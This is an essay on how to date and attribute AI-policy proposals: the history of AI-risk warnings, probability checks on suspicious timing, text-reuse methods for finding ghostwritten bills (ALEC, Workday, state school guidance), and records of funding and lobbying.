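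Good also changed his mind, and going by publication would date the change fifteen years too late. His 1965 paper had opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, Good wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony in 1998, in which he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and probably only his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, and he published it in a book in 2013.

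### Records and their weaknesses

Services such as the Internet Archive save dated copies of web pages. A saved copy is good evidence that the text was online on the copy's date, but it doesn't show when someone wrote it. There may also be no copy from the weeks that matter.

The date a site prints on its own page is weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) is dated 18 January 2017 and describes a meeting earlier that month at Asilomar, California, which produced a list of AI principles. But it also states that the principles "have since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles". Nobody could have known that within days of the meeting, so someone almost certainly edited the page later. Only an early archived copy could show what it originally contained.

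Document metadata, the information stored with a file about who made it and when, can give the wrong date. Copying or converting a file can reset its creation date, and a user can change the date deliberately. Metadata is more convincing when it agrees with a record the file's author did not control, such as a recipient's copy of an email.

Legislative dockets, the official logs of each bill's progress, give the day a bill was formally introduced but not when drafting began. Where a secondary source leaves out the dates, bill numbers can help establish the order, since each chamber of Congress generally numbers its bills as members introduce them. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list, includes a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (S.4214 in the Senate, H.R.9442 in the House) and the NO FAKES Act of 2026, on digital replicas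 of people (S.4561 and H.R.8915). By number, the data-centre bill came before NO FAKES in the Senate but after it in the House. If the sponsors of NO FAKES introduced their two versions at about the same time, the data-centre bill reached the Senate some time before the House, and anyone who looked only at its House number would date it too late. The tracker's link for the Senate version of NO FAKES leads to S.4591, not S.4561, so the tracker needs checking against the docket, although the order is the same with either number.

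### From 1951 to the end of 2025

Turing was warning about intelligent machines before Good's talks. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying in 1951, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing added that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species, and he called this a "new danger". The date of another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), is less certain, and a catalogue lists it as "c.1951". Turing gave it on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, which was named after the year it first aired but ran for several years, so the name shows only that the talk was no earlier than 1951.

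Good's paper is often misquoted in a way that affects the chronology. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that writers almost always leave out this condition. In *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) ends the quoted sentence before the condition without marking the cut. A reader who knew only that version would think Good first worried about control in 1998, when he had done so by 1965 at the latest.

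The idea reached a wider public in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed conference in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the organisers, and Elon Musk, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the speakers and panellists. The conference produced an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Participants saw the letter at the meeting, according to a participant's note from Bostrom's research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it to the public on 11 January.

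The Puerto Rico programme also included a morning on law, at which the organisers asked how to improve the law "to best protect the AI industry and consumers". Their main example was the lawsuits that makers of self-driving cars would face, and the panel included Google's general counsel. The programme shows that the movement was discussing legislation eight years before the public campaigns of 2023, but not that it was planning to halt AI development. Because the organisers barred the press and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission, the programme is better evidence of the subjects than of what people said about them.

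The Asilomar principles came two years later. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the page that carries their text, is dated 11 August 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute dates the meeting to 3–8 January, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) was already discussing the principles on 2 February. Before the meeting, the organisers compiled views from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed invitees and revised the list heavily. Groups at the meeting edited the list further, and at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final version.

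Governments were also working on AI rules before the release of ChatGPT, mostly to address other dangers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent independent audit for bias. It also dates the announcement of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to 2021. Several of the later dates below come from that paper and from *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023), a critical history of the AI safety field.

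| Date | Event or proposal | What people warned of or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing's warning | Machines might think more intelligently than people |
| 1962–65 | Good's talks, drafts and paper | Build an ultraintelligent machine early, if it is docile enough |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Advanced AI could threaten human existence |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
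| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Cooperation on safety, and strict controls on self-improving systems |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Duties that depend on a system's level of risk |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to warn of the risks; experts and executives sign the extinction statement | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority |
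| October 2023 | US executive order | Rules for the government's own use of AI, and guidelines for safe systems |
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | International cooperation on AI safety |
| 2024 | Colorado passes SB 24-205; California enacts some 17 narrower laws, but its governor vetoes SB 1047 | In Colorado, reasonable care to avoid discrimination; in SB 1047, precautions against catastrophe |
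| January 2025 | The Trump administration revokes the executive order | American dominance in AI |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Late 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act | Safety duties for developers of the most capable models |

The European proposal and New York City's law came before both ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so they cannot have been responses to either. Anyone who claims that all AI regulation came from the campaign against extinction has to explain why these earlier measures dealt with matters such as hiring.

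The table also counts against the idea that advocates had one policy in mind from the beginning. I. J. Good used the intelligence explosion as a reason to build an ultraintelligent machine sooner. The Puerto Rico letter called for research, the Asilomar principles for restraint by developers, the pause letter for a six-month delay, and the 2025 statement for a prohibition. Critics may argue that each request prepared the public for a larger one. Advocates can answer that they asked for more because the systems grew more capable over the same years.

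Some people may have had stricter remedies in mind from early on. In his December 2015 review essay, *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015) interpreted Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation and perhaps restricting advanced AI development to government-approved researchers. Goertzel chaired an AI company and was disputing Bostrom's case, so his summary shows how an opponent understood Bostrom's book at the time. One would need to consult the book to establish what Bostrom himself proposed.

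### Telling a forecast from a fixed agenda

Turing's warning came some seventy years before ChatGPT. That gap is consistent with a fixed agenda, but also with a sincere forecast, since any forecast has to come before the event. The same is true of an early draft of a bill.

To tell a forecast from a fixed agenda, one can ask whether the early warnings were specific, whether they could have been proved wrong, and whether the people who made them revised them when they were. A forecaster who names a result and a date risks being wrong. Someone with a fixed agenda would tend to avoid dates, or keep making the same demand whatever happened.

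Good does well on the first two questions because he defined his machine and predicted when it would be built. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His record on revision is mixed. His 1998 note reversed his view of the outcome, from rescue to extinction, because he thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. He was not responding to a missed deadline, since the century had two years left. Still, he had been on record for decades as wanting the machine built and had nothing obvious to gain by calling humans lemmings in a note that almost nobody saw, so the note is much better evidence of his sincerity than of his accuracy.

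Turing said that a machine "might" outthink people but gave no date, so his remark could hardly have been proved wrong. Bostrom's book gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of this century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Few outcomes would contradict that estimate, though it may be an honest statement of uncertainty. Neither statement therefore deserves much credit as a forecast.

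Some warnings are precautions rather than forecasts. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published on the Asilomar principles, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued for assuming that AI will become maximally capable, as cryptographers assume the worst case, and said that if this proved wrong "we will still be in great shape". No result could refute that assumption, because he proposed it as a precaution. It has to be judged by whether the benefits of the precaution outweigh its drawbacks, which his comment doesn't discuss.

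The same questions should be asked of people who play down the danger. In the same set of comments, Dan Weld, another computer scientist, objected that one principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI might come very soon. He was far more worried about job loss and terrorists' use of AI. He didn't name a date before which superhuman AI would not arrive, so his comment is no easier to check than Turing's.

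According to Ahmed, AI safety organisations hire forecasters to predict when a model will reach a given score on a test. If a model reaches it early, some people in the field take this as a sign that development is outrunning safety work and that the work needs more money. The inference has some merit, but an investigator should also look at what the same people said when models arrived late. Saying that the need was now less urgent would suggest they were using the prediction to check their view, while asking for more money either way would show that it made no difference to their demands.

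The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists research on past periods of excessive optimism and excessive pessimism about AI, and on "underclaiming". Errors in both directions are a reason to score a person's predictions, counting failures as well as successes, before trusting or dismissing them.

### How often a bill precedes an event by chance

Suppose someone drafted a relevant bill in the ten days before an accident. Before treating the timing as suspicious, we need to work out how often it would happen by chance, because people draft bills about AI all the time.

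Suppose an average of three relevant bills appear in a 30-day month, or one every ten days. If they appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given ten-day period is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If instead exactly three bills fall on random days of the month, each has a two-in-three chance of missing that period, so the chance that at least one falls within it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

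Steptoe's tracker allows a rough estimate of the actual rate of AI measures in Congress. On 3 August 2026, 577 days after the current Congress first met on 3 January 2025, it listed 27 measures on civil liberties and consumer protection and at least 14 that restrict developers and deployers of AI. The 41 measures average about 2.1 per 30 days, and the 14 restrictions about 0.7.

| What counts as a relevant bill | Number | Expected in ten days | Chance of at least one |
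|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate | 3 in 30 days | 1.00 | 63% |
| All 41 measures | 41 in 577 days | 0.71 | 51% |
| Restrictions on developers and deployers | 14 in 577 days | 0.24 | 22% |
| The data-centre moratorium alone | 1 in 577 days | 0.02 | 2% |

How likely the coincidence looks depends mostly on which measures count as relevant. The 41 measures include bills on robocalls, musicians' royalties and sports betting, and a robocall bill would not be suspicious just because it came shortly before a break-in by AI agents. The 14 restrictions are also a mixed group, and several concern chatbots for children or exports to China. A category with only one bill is too small to give a reliable rate. The investigator should choose the category before looking at the dates, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick one that makes the coincidence look likely or unlikely.

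Steptoe describes its list as selective and does not cover state bills, so the true rate of introduction is higher. The rate of drafting is higher still, because many drafts never reach Congress. The list also counts some proposals twice, since it includes both the 2025 and 2026 versions of NO FAKES, and a children's online safety package that incorporates another bill on the list. Bills probably also bunch together, for example when lawmakers respond to the same scandal. For a given average rate, bunching lowers the chance that a randomly chosen ten-day period contains at least one bill.

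Checking several events makes a coincidence easier to find. At the rate for the 14 restrictions, a critic who checks the ten days before one event has a 22% chance of finding at least one bill. Checking the ten days before each of three well-separated events raises that chance to 52%. If the critic reports only the event that matched, readers will think the chance was 22%.

Even a rare coincidence in timing suggests planning only if someone could have arranged it. Advocates who had invented a danger would not know in advance when a genuine accident would happen, so the theory that they invented it gives no particular reason to expect a draft ten days before the accident. It might give a reason to expect a draft ten days before a resignation, if they had planned the resignation.

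### Common errors

People often assume a proposal was drafted when it was published or formally introduced. This makes proposals look newer than they are, which favours the reaction account. NO FAKES had the same two lead sponsors in 2025 and 2026, so any explanation of what prompted the 2026 bill has to start with the earlier version. For a contested bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act, the relevant date is that of the earliest draft. Policy research is also hard to date, because much of it is unpublished. Partly for that reason, *Advanced AI governance* estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, so a search of published papers will often miss the first statement of an idea.

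Another error is to choose a start date that suits the story. Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University traced the ideas of AI safety to effective altruism and longtermism, the concern with humanity's distant future. That is a sensible starting point for a history of the field's funding and institutions, but a history of the worry itself would then begin half a century too late and make the worry look like the movement's product. Advocates who begin with Turing gain prestige from their association with a famous scientist who asked for none of their policies. The worry can be traced back further still, to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, whom Gray quotes predicting that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world".

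Matching words can also mislead. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge repeats a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technological progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Good described something much closer to Vinge's idea but never used the word. A search for "singularity" would therefore find von Neumann's remark but miss Good's closer precedent. The relevant date is that of the first text to make the claim, whatever term it uses.

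The hardest error to notice is leaving out the proposals that failed. A critic who works backwards from a successful law will find that someone had prepared it, and may conclude that the preparation explains the success, but failed proposals were prepared too. Canada's act went part of the way through Parliament and lapsed when the session ended. The pause letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but the companies did not pause for the proposed six months. Of the 41 federal measures in Steptoe's list, only one had become law by August 2026, and it concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent. A fair test would list every proposal that groups had ready before an event and count how many advanced afterwards. If only one in forty did, having a draft ready would not be enough to explain why that one succeeded.

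## Finding out who wrote a proposal

A dated draft shows that a proposal existed by a certain day, but often not who wrote it, and the name on a bill is a poor guide to its author. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, used to collect ideas at meetings of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft bills together. He said that back home he would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine'" (quoted in Hertel-Fernandez, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, 2014). People on every side of the AI dispute suspect their opponents of this kind of ghostwriting. Investigators can test such suspicions by looking for records and witnesses and comparing texts.

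### Records and witnesses

The best evidence is a drafting record, the series of drafts, comments and emails that shows who changed what, but outsiders seldom see one. ALEC keeps the minutes of its drafting sessions private, and bills based on its models do not credit the groups involved, according to Harvard Political Review's *Ghostwriting the Government*. Reporters and scholars can request officials' correspondence under public-records laws, but the federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies, not Congress, and some state legislatures exempt much of theirs. When a request turns up nothing, the reason may be only that the law did not require anyone to search.

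Some governments publish a record of their deliberations. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) counted 31 American states with committees to study AI, and 18 of those states had published reports. They point out that a committee's report shows the concerns and disagreements behind a decision, while a bill contains only the outcome. If a provision appears in such a report before any outside group proposed it, that is evidence against outside authorship, unless an outside group advised the committee.

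Interviews can supply information missing from the documents, but participants have reasons to distort their accounts. A lobbyist may exaggerate his role to impress clients, and a legislator may play down the lobbyist's role. The most useful statements go against the speaker's interest, as when a legislator admits that a company sent him the text.

Sometimes the outside group's role is on the public record. In most American legislatures, a bill's "sponsor" is the member who introduces it. In California, that member is the bill's "author", and a "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposed the bill or helped write it. A critic who doesn't know this may claim to have discovered a role that the organisation had openly declared.

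### ALEC's model bills

A model bill is a ready-made text that legislators can introduce in their own states. Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, studied the model bills of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) because leaked documents gave an unusually clear view of them. At the time of his study, companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong to ALEC, while legislators paid $50. Task forces of corporate members and legislators wrote the bills, and the corporate members could in practice block drafts that most of the legislators preferred.

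He began with an internal ALEC scorecard that listed the 231 laws states had enacted from ALEC's model bills in 1995. He combined it with a survey from the same year in which state legislators described how they spent their time and which groups supported them. He expected legislators to rely on ALEC when they had little time or staff to develop policy themselves, especially if they already sympathised with business.

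The results were consistent with this. The median state enacted three ALEC bills. His statistical model predicted 14 in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about two where they spent the most. He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states and found that 53% had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Those who led no committees, and so had less access to expert staff, drew about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those who held three or more leadership posts. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% compared with 10%. He found no clear difference among the most liberal.

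Interviews and archives supported his explanation. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". Outside the legislative session, his only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week.

ALEC had a motive to exaggerate its success on the scorecard, but it meant the document for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the listed proposals in the ten states to actual legislation. However, he had the scorecard for only one year. He also could not show what the same legislators would have done without ALEC, and a conservative legislature might have passed similar laws in its own words.

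*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, a later paper, compared the text of nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It estimates that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from those proposals. These were about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted, so the derived bills seem to have passed about as often as others. A ready-made text evidently helped legislators introduce bills, but these figures give no sign that it helped the bills pass.

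Advocacy groups and unions write model bills too, as businesses do. National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* lists groups on the right and the left that do so, though it quotes a journalist who thinks the left has been far less effective. On AI, the Communications Workers of America (CWA, 2026) tells its members about a menu of model legislation on automated surveillance and management from a committee of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. If a union's draft turns up in a state law, that is the same kind of evidence as a company's draft turning up in one.

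### Comparing texts step by step

Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, and investigators use it as evidence of a common source. The simplest method splits each text into short overlapping sequences of words and counts how many the texts share. For example, suppose one invented sentence reads "Each developer must report any serious safety incident to the attorney general" and another reads "A developer must report any serious safety incident to the state agency." Each contains eight five-word sequences, and five of these appear in both.

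| Starting word | "Each developer..." | "A developer..." | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each developer must report any | a developer must report any | No |
| 2 | developer must report any serious | developer must report any serious | Yes |
| 3 | must report any serious safety | must report any serious safety | Yes |
| 4 | report any serious safety incident | report any serious safety incident | Yes |
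| 5 | any serious safety incident to | any serious safety incident to | Yes |
| 6 | serious safety incident to the | serious safety incident to the | Yes |
| 7 | safety incident to the attorney | safety incident to the state | No |
| 8 | incident to the attorney general | incident to the state agency | No |

The two sentences have eight sequences each and share five, so together they contain eleven distinct sequences (8 + 8 − 5). Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct ones gives 5/11, or about 0.45. The score is 0 for texts with no sequences in common and 1 for texts with identical sets of sequences.

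Small changes lower this score sharply. If someone copies a twelve-word sentence but replaces the sixth word, five of its eight sequences change, and the score falls from 1 to 3/13, or about 0.23. Thompson's light disguise might therefore have been enough to hide a copied bill from this test.

The score is also misleading when a long bill contains a short model. A 100-word model has 96 five-word sequences and a 10,000-word bill has 9,996. Even if the bill contains the entire model, the score is 96/9,996, which is less than 0.01. In such cases it is better to divide the number of shared sequences by the number in the model alone, which here gives 96/96, or 1.

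Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, dealt with both difficulties by using local alignment, a method biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It finds the stretches where two texts match best and ignores the text around them. Wilkerson and colleagues started from ten consecutive words shared by sections of two different bills and extended the match character by character. Each matching character added 2 points and each mismatch subtracted 1. Where one text had words that the other lacked, they subtracted 5 points for the gap and another half point for each character in it. A stretch ended where the mismatches became too numerous. An inserted phrase of twelve characters therefore subtracts 11 points and the next six matching characters add 12, so the method can still detect a copied passage after small edits.

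They applied the method to every version of every bill in the Congress of 2009–10. These 28,891 texts contained 119,704 distinct sections, which can form 7.2 billion pairs. To save computing time, they aligned only the roughly 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences.

Two bills can get a high score without sharing an idea, because drafters reuse standard wording, known as boilerplate, whatever the subject. Congress regularly uses nearly identical terms to authorise money, order reports, set up commissions and protect whistleblowers. Most bills on opioids also include a standardised definition of opioids, according to the National Press Foundation. Two AI bills may likewise share a long definition of artificial intelligence because both drafters took it from an existing statute.

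Wilkerson and colleagues had people read 3,400 of the stronger matches with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law known as Obamacare. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea, which the researchers defined as a grant of legal authority, such as a duty on employers. Boilerplate was the largest category. They trained a program to recognise and remove it, then set a minimum score of 1,046 for the remaining pairs. That cutoff caught 97% of the genuine matches in their tests, but about a third of the pairs it selected were still false. Most of these false matches were boilerplate the program had missed, so they improved the filter before drawing conclusions.

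Filtering out common text can make model legislation harder to detect. One of the filters Wilkerson and colleagues used discarded ten-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times, because they assumed such text had little to do with policy. If enough legislators copied the same model bill, a filter like this might delete the wording that would show they had copied it.

The method nevertheless found connections that official records had missed. Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills (232 in the paper's discussion). Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the earlier bills, though every Republican opposed the final law. One provision, which requires employers to give new mothers time and a private place to express breast milk, matched a Senate bill that had never left committee,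 although the matching text covered little more than half of either section. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had sponsored the identical House bill, confirmed on her website that the provision came from her bill.

Maloney's confirmation was valuable because the method cannot establish who influenced whom. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their claims about influence rested on assumptions and context. An earlier date doesn't always show who copied whom, since drafts circulate before publication and both texts may draw on an older third one. There may also have been no copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which compares the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems, notes that such lists may resemble each other because officials face similar problems, follow the same widespread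 norms or have few terms for describing AI.

Researchers can also trace how ideas from other sources enter a bill. *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a study of Congress, looks for wording from hearing testimony that reappears in later bills. Newer tools look for similar meaning as well as similar words. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes having a language model search a database for relevant bills and then run programs that score their similarity. This should catch more of the copies that have been reworded, but it will also turn up bills whose drafters had the same idea independently, so investigators will need records and witnesses even more to tell them apart.

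### State guidance on AI in schools

AI policy already has a clear example of copying, and the copied text encouraged the use of AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico with a toolkit from TeachAI, an initiative that the non-profit Code.org helped to launch. Wyoming's guidance used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

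Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents. These phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words produces 91 of them, and the total is equivalent to about 69 such passages. They also used software that represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and found 88 shared sentences that were almost identical by that measure.

They also traced citations and credits. Of the 36 documents, 28 openly cited TeachAI. States cited one another 61 times, but only eight of those citations acknowledged taking something specific, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. Of the 22 documents that credited contributors, 21 cited a non-profit but only seven named one as a contributor, so someone who looked only at the credits would have missed most of the outside influence.

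Of the documents, 86% said, often in urgent terms, that schools should prepare pupils for work in a world with AI. Memon and colleagues note that technology companies fund Code.org, but they think the urgent language may come less from corporate influence than from the states' habit of relying on outsiders for knowledge. Departments with little time or expertise turned to organisations they regarded as experts, much as busy legislators turned to ALEC.

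### The Workday draft

The best-documented case of a company's involvement in AI legislation concerns Workday and the software it sells to help employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. In early 2024, a reporter obtained a draft bill from the company, marked confidential, and compared it with bills in six states. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported closely similar language in all of them.

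| State | Bill introduced (2024) | Evidence about Workday's role beyond the wording |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | None reported |
| Washington | 8 January | Representative Clyde Shavers said he collaborated with Workday and other technology companies |
| Connecticut | 7 February | Senator James Maroney said Workday sent him its model and he considered its ideas |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
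| Illinois | 8 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| California | 15 February | A press release for the bill quoted Workday as "pleased to have contributed to its development" |

In Connecticut, California and Washington, the sponsors confirmed that Workday took part, and in Connecticut the key language matched almost word for word. Workday's denials for Rhode Island and Illinois could be true despite the matching text, because the wording could have arrived through other legislators. Maroney led a working group of legislators from many states, and Shavers said he had spoken to the Californian legislator. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's group on 1 March, but all six bills had already appeared by then, so the presentation cannot explain them. However, the company's lobbyist, Chandler Morse, had told Maryland lawmakers the previous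 October that he was holding talks in at least five state capitals. Nobody introduced a bill in Maryland, so an investigator who looked only at the six matches would overestimate how often the lobbying worked.

The most disputed passage limits the rules to software developed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it a loophole that swallows the entire law, because employers could say that a human made the final choice, and the bills required no independent audit to check that claim. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person remains accountable.

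That passage is only about 130 characters long, so even an exact copy would score roughly 260 on the scale Wilkerson and colleagues used, far below their minimum of 1,046. Their threshold suited whole provisions of federal law. A few words can decide whom a law covers, so investigators also have to read the definitions.

The case is good evidence for part of the company-strategy account, since a company wrote rules for its own products and took them from state to state. But the account also says that companies promote talk of extreme risk to get such rules passed, and Workday spoke instead of responsible AI and consistent rules between states. Workday's authorship also doesn't show that the underlying problem, discrimination by hiring software, was invented. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, is suing Workday over more than 100 rejections that he blames on its software. The company says the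 suit has no merit. Critics of the draft bill complained that it did too little about such discrimination.

### Compute thresholds, SB 1047 and SB 53

Rules for the most capable AI models often depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough sign of capability because a developer can calculate it before testing the model. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10^25. Later state laws on frontier AI also rely on training compute.

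One way to trace such a threshold is to look for earlier research papers that proposed one. Comparing texts helps little because the threshold is a single number. A matching number would also be weak evidence, because people who want a power of ten slightly above the largest models of the day have only one or two to choose from and could easily pick the same one independently. The American and European figures differ by a factor of ten, so copying one number cannot explain both, although officials in both places could have taken the general idea from the same research.

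The numbers alone don't establish a documentary link. That would take something more specific, such as a draft that cites a paper, a message between a researcher and an official, or an account from someone who helped choose the figure. Shared technical language with an unusual exception or an odd choice of units would be better evidence than the numbers, because two drafters are less likely to invent the same peculiarity independently.

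California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, had declared outside sponsors, under the Californian practice described above. Critics can still ask who paid those groups, but they can't fairly call the groups' role hidden.

It is harder to work out how much of SB 1047 survived in SB 53, which California enacted the following year. An investigator could compare the two bills section by section, set aside the wording that is standard in Californian statutes, and sort the remaining provisions into those the legislature kept, changed, dropped or added. Events after the veto cannot have prompted a provision that was already in SB 1047. A new provision must have come from another source, perhaps critics of the earlier bill. Opponents who help defeat a bill can influence its successor without drafting any of it, because the new drafters know what to avoid.

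The sponsors of a defeated bill may also deserve more credit than the record gives them. Wilkerson and colleagues cite the American car safety law of 1966, for which Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Gaylord Nelson had pressed early on. Warren Magnuson, a powerful committee chairman, displaced them when a law came within reach. A history of the successful bill alone would leave out Ribicoff and Nelson, who had done much of the early work.

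### The proposal to override state AI laws

Opponents of state regulation have a recurring proposal of their own, which is that federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Migineishvili and colleagues give some idea of why pre-emption became urgent for companies. States had enacted only one AI-related law in 2016, but more than 131 by 2024. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, under which states that restricted AI expansion could lose federal money. Congress rejected it in 2025.

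The idea returned in 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Leicht describes the draft as a bargain in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would pre-empt many state laws on AI development, which Leicht says the industry has long requested. Opponents of state regulation and safety advocates therefore both had their remedies ready before the events of 2026, and this is no more reason to doubt the honesty of one group than the other.

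Leicht reports that prominent safety groups rejected the draft and saw pre-emption as a sign of industry capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some of its firms, at the public's expense. This accusation needs the same evidence as a claim that effective altruists wrote a safety bill. A long-standing request from industry is a reason to look for industry's wording in the draft, but it is weaker evidence than The Record had in the Workday case. There, The Record had the company's text, and a legislator, Maroney, confirmed receiving it.

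The draft's contents give mixed evidence about who wrote it. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, says the draft would leave states free to regulate AI in employment, so a company that wanted to escape state rules on hiring software would gain little from it. A text comparison would probably link the draft's safety provisions to state laws that safety groups had supported, but those groups opposed the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that, according to Leicht, did not mention the merits of the safety provisions. Leicht admits to liking the draft, so his account of the campaign is not neutral. But anyone can check that the groups opposed the draft, and their opposition shows that people may fight a bill that contains their own ideas.

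### What authorship proves

Evidence that a group wrote part of a law shows that it had access to lawmakers and some influence on the text, but not how much influence. Shavers, for example, consulted several companies, and Maroney said that his bill was still changing. The group might also have supplied wording for something that legislators already intended to do. To show that the group changed their minds, investigators would want a record of what the legislators planned before hearing from it.

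Knowing who wrote a proposal is much less useful for judging sincerity. Patrick Hope, a co-chair of the Virginia Progressive Caucus, said that some of his colleagues introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only that the bills were good for business. By his account, they lacked staff and had not heard how workers might be affected, so they were uninformed rather than dishonest. Showing that the writers of a model bill acted in bad faith would still require their private admissions, which a drafting record may contain.

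Knowing who wrote a proposal also doesn't show whether the problem is real or the remedy sensible. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats enacted in 2010 over the opposition of every Republican in Congress, required most Americans to have health insurance. Wilkerson and colleagues recount that Republicans had proposed that requirement in 1993 as part of their alternatives to President Clinton's health plan, and that Mitt Romney, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, supported it there in 2006. Romney said he got the idea from his fellow Republican Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Someone who judged the requirement by who proposed it would have called it part of a conservative agenda in 1993 and a progressive one in 2010, and still not known how many people lacked insurance or whether the requirement would help them.

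## Tracing money, staff and access

People who write none of a law can still shape it by paying for the research that officials read, covering the salary of an adviser in a senator's office, or getting a meeting that their opponents cannot. Critics of effective altruism and critics of the AI industry both rely heavily on evidence of such funding, staffing and access, much of which is public. This evidence shows fairly reliably who was in a position to influence a decision, but it is much harder to establish whether they did.

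### What each record can show

No single register covers money, staff and meetings, so an investigator has to combine several.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grant databases, which some foundations publish | Recipient, amount, date and stated purpose | Grants the foundation chose not to list, and how the recipient spent unrestricted money |
| Tax returns of American non-profits | Total income, grants paid and senior salaries | The names of most donors; the returns also appear many months after the spending |
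| Federal lobbying reports | Quarterly spending, the lobbyists' names, and the subjects they raised | The position they took, and how much they spent on each subject |
| Campaign finance reports | Donors, amounts and dates for political committees | The original donors, if the money came through a non-profit that need not name them |
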